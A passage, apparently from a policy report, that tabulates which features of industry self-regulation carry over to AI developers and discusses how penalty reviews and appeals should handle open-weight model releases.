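| Agency approval of each rule | Changes | The agency can approve limits and methods while staff replace worn-out test questions |
| Public comment and open records | Changes | The public can see limits, sample sizes and results, but not hazardous tasks |
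| Industry seats on the board | Changes | With about a dozen members, a few companies could control the industry's votes |
| Inspection by peers | Changes | Trade secrets require full-time inspectors instead of rivals' employees |
| Review before a serious penalty takes effect | Changes | Delay could let a dangerous model spread |
| Insurance and shared liability | Changes | They can reward basic precautions but cannot cover a catastrophe |
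| Shared fate as the main reason to obey | No | Rivals at home and abroad can gain from one developer's trouble |
| Safety records built up over decades | No | Models change within months, and the worst outcomes have not yet happened |
| Control through a single shared system | No | Developers have several sources of computing power |
| Years of private pressure on a poor performer | No | A developer can release several models in that time |

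The entry on penalties needs the most care. As with Alpine's expulsion, the harm could come before the review, since a developer could lose billions while a private body wrongly blocked its model. But if the developer releases an open-weight model during the appeal, people will download copies that nobody can recall, so winning the case later would not help the regulator.

Cato suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for these reviews and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards while it appeals. Releasing during an appeal could work for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch the model off if it loses the appeal. A developer would have to wait for the agency's ruling before releasing open weights.
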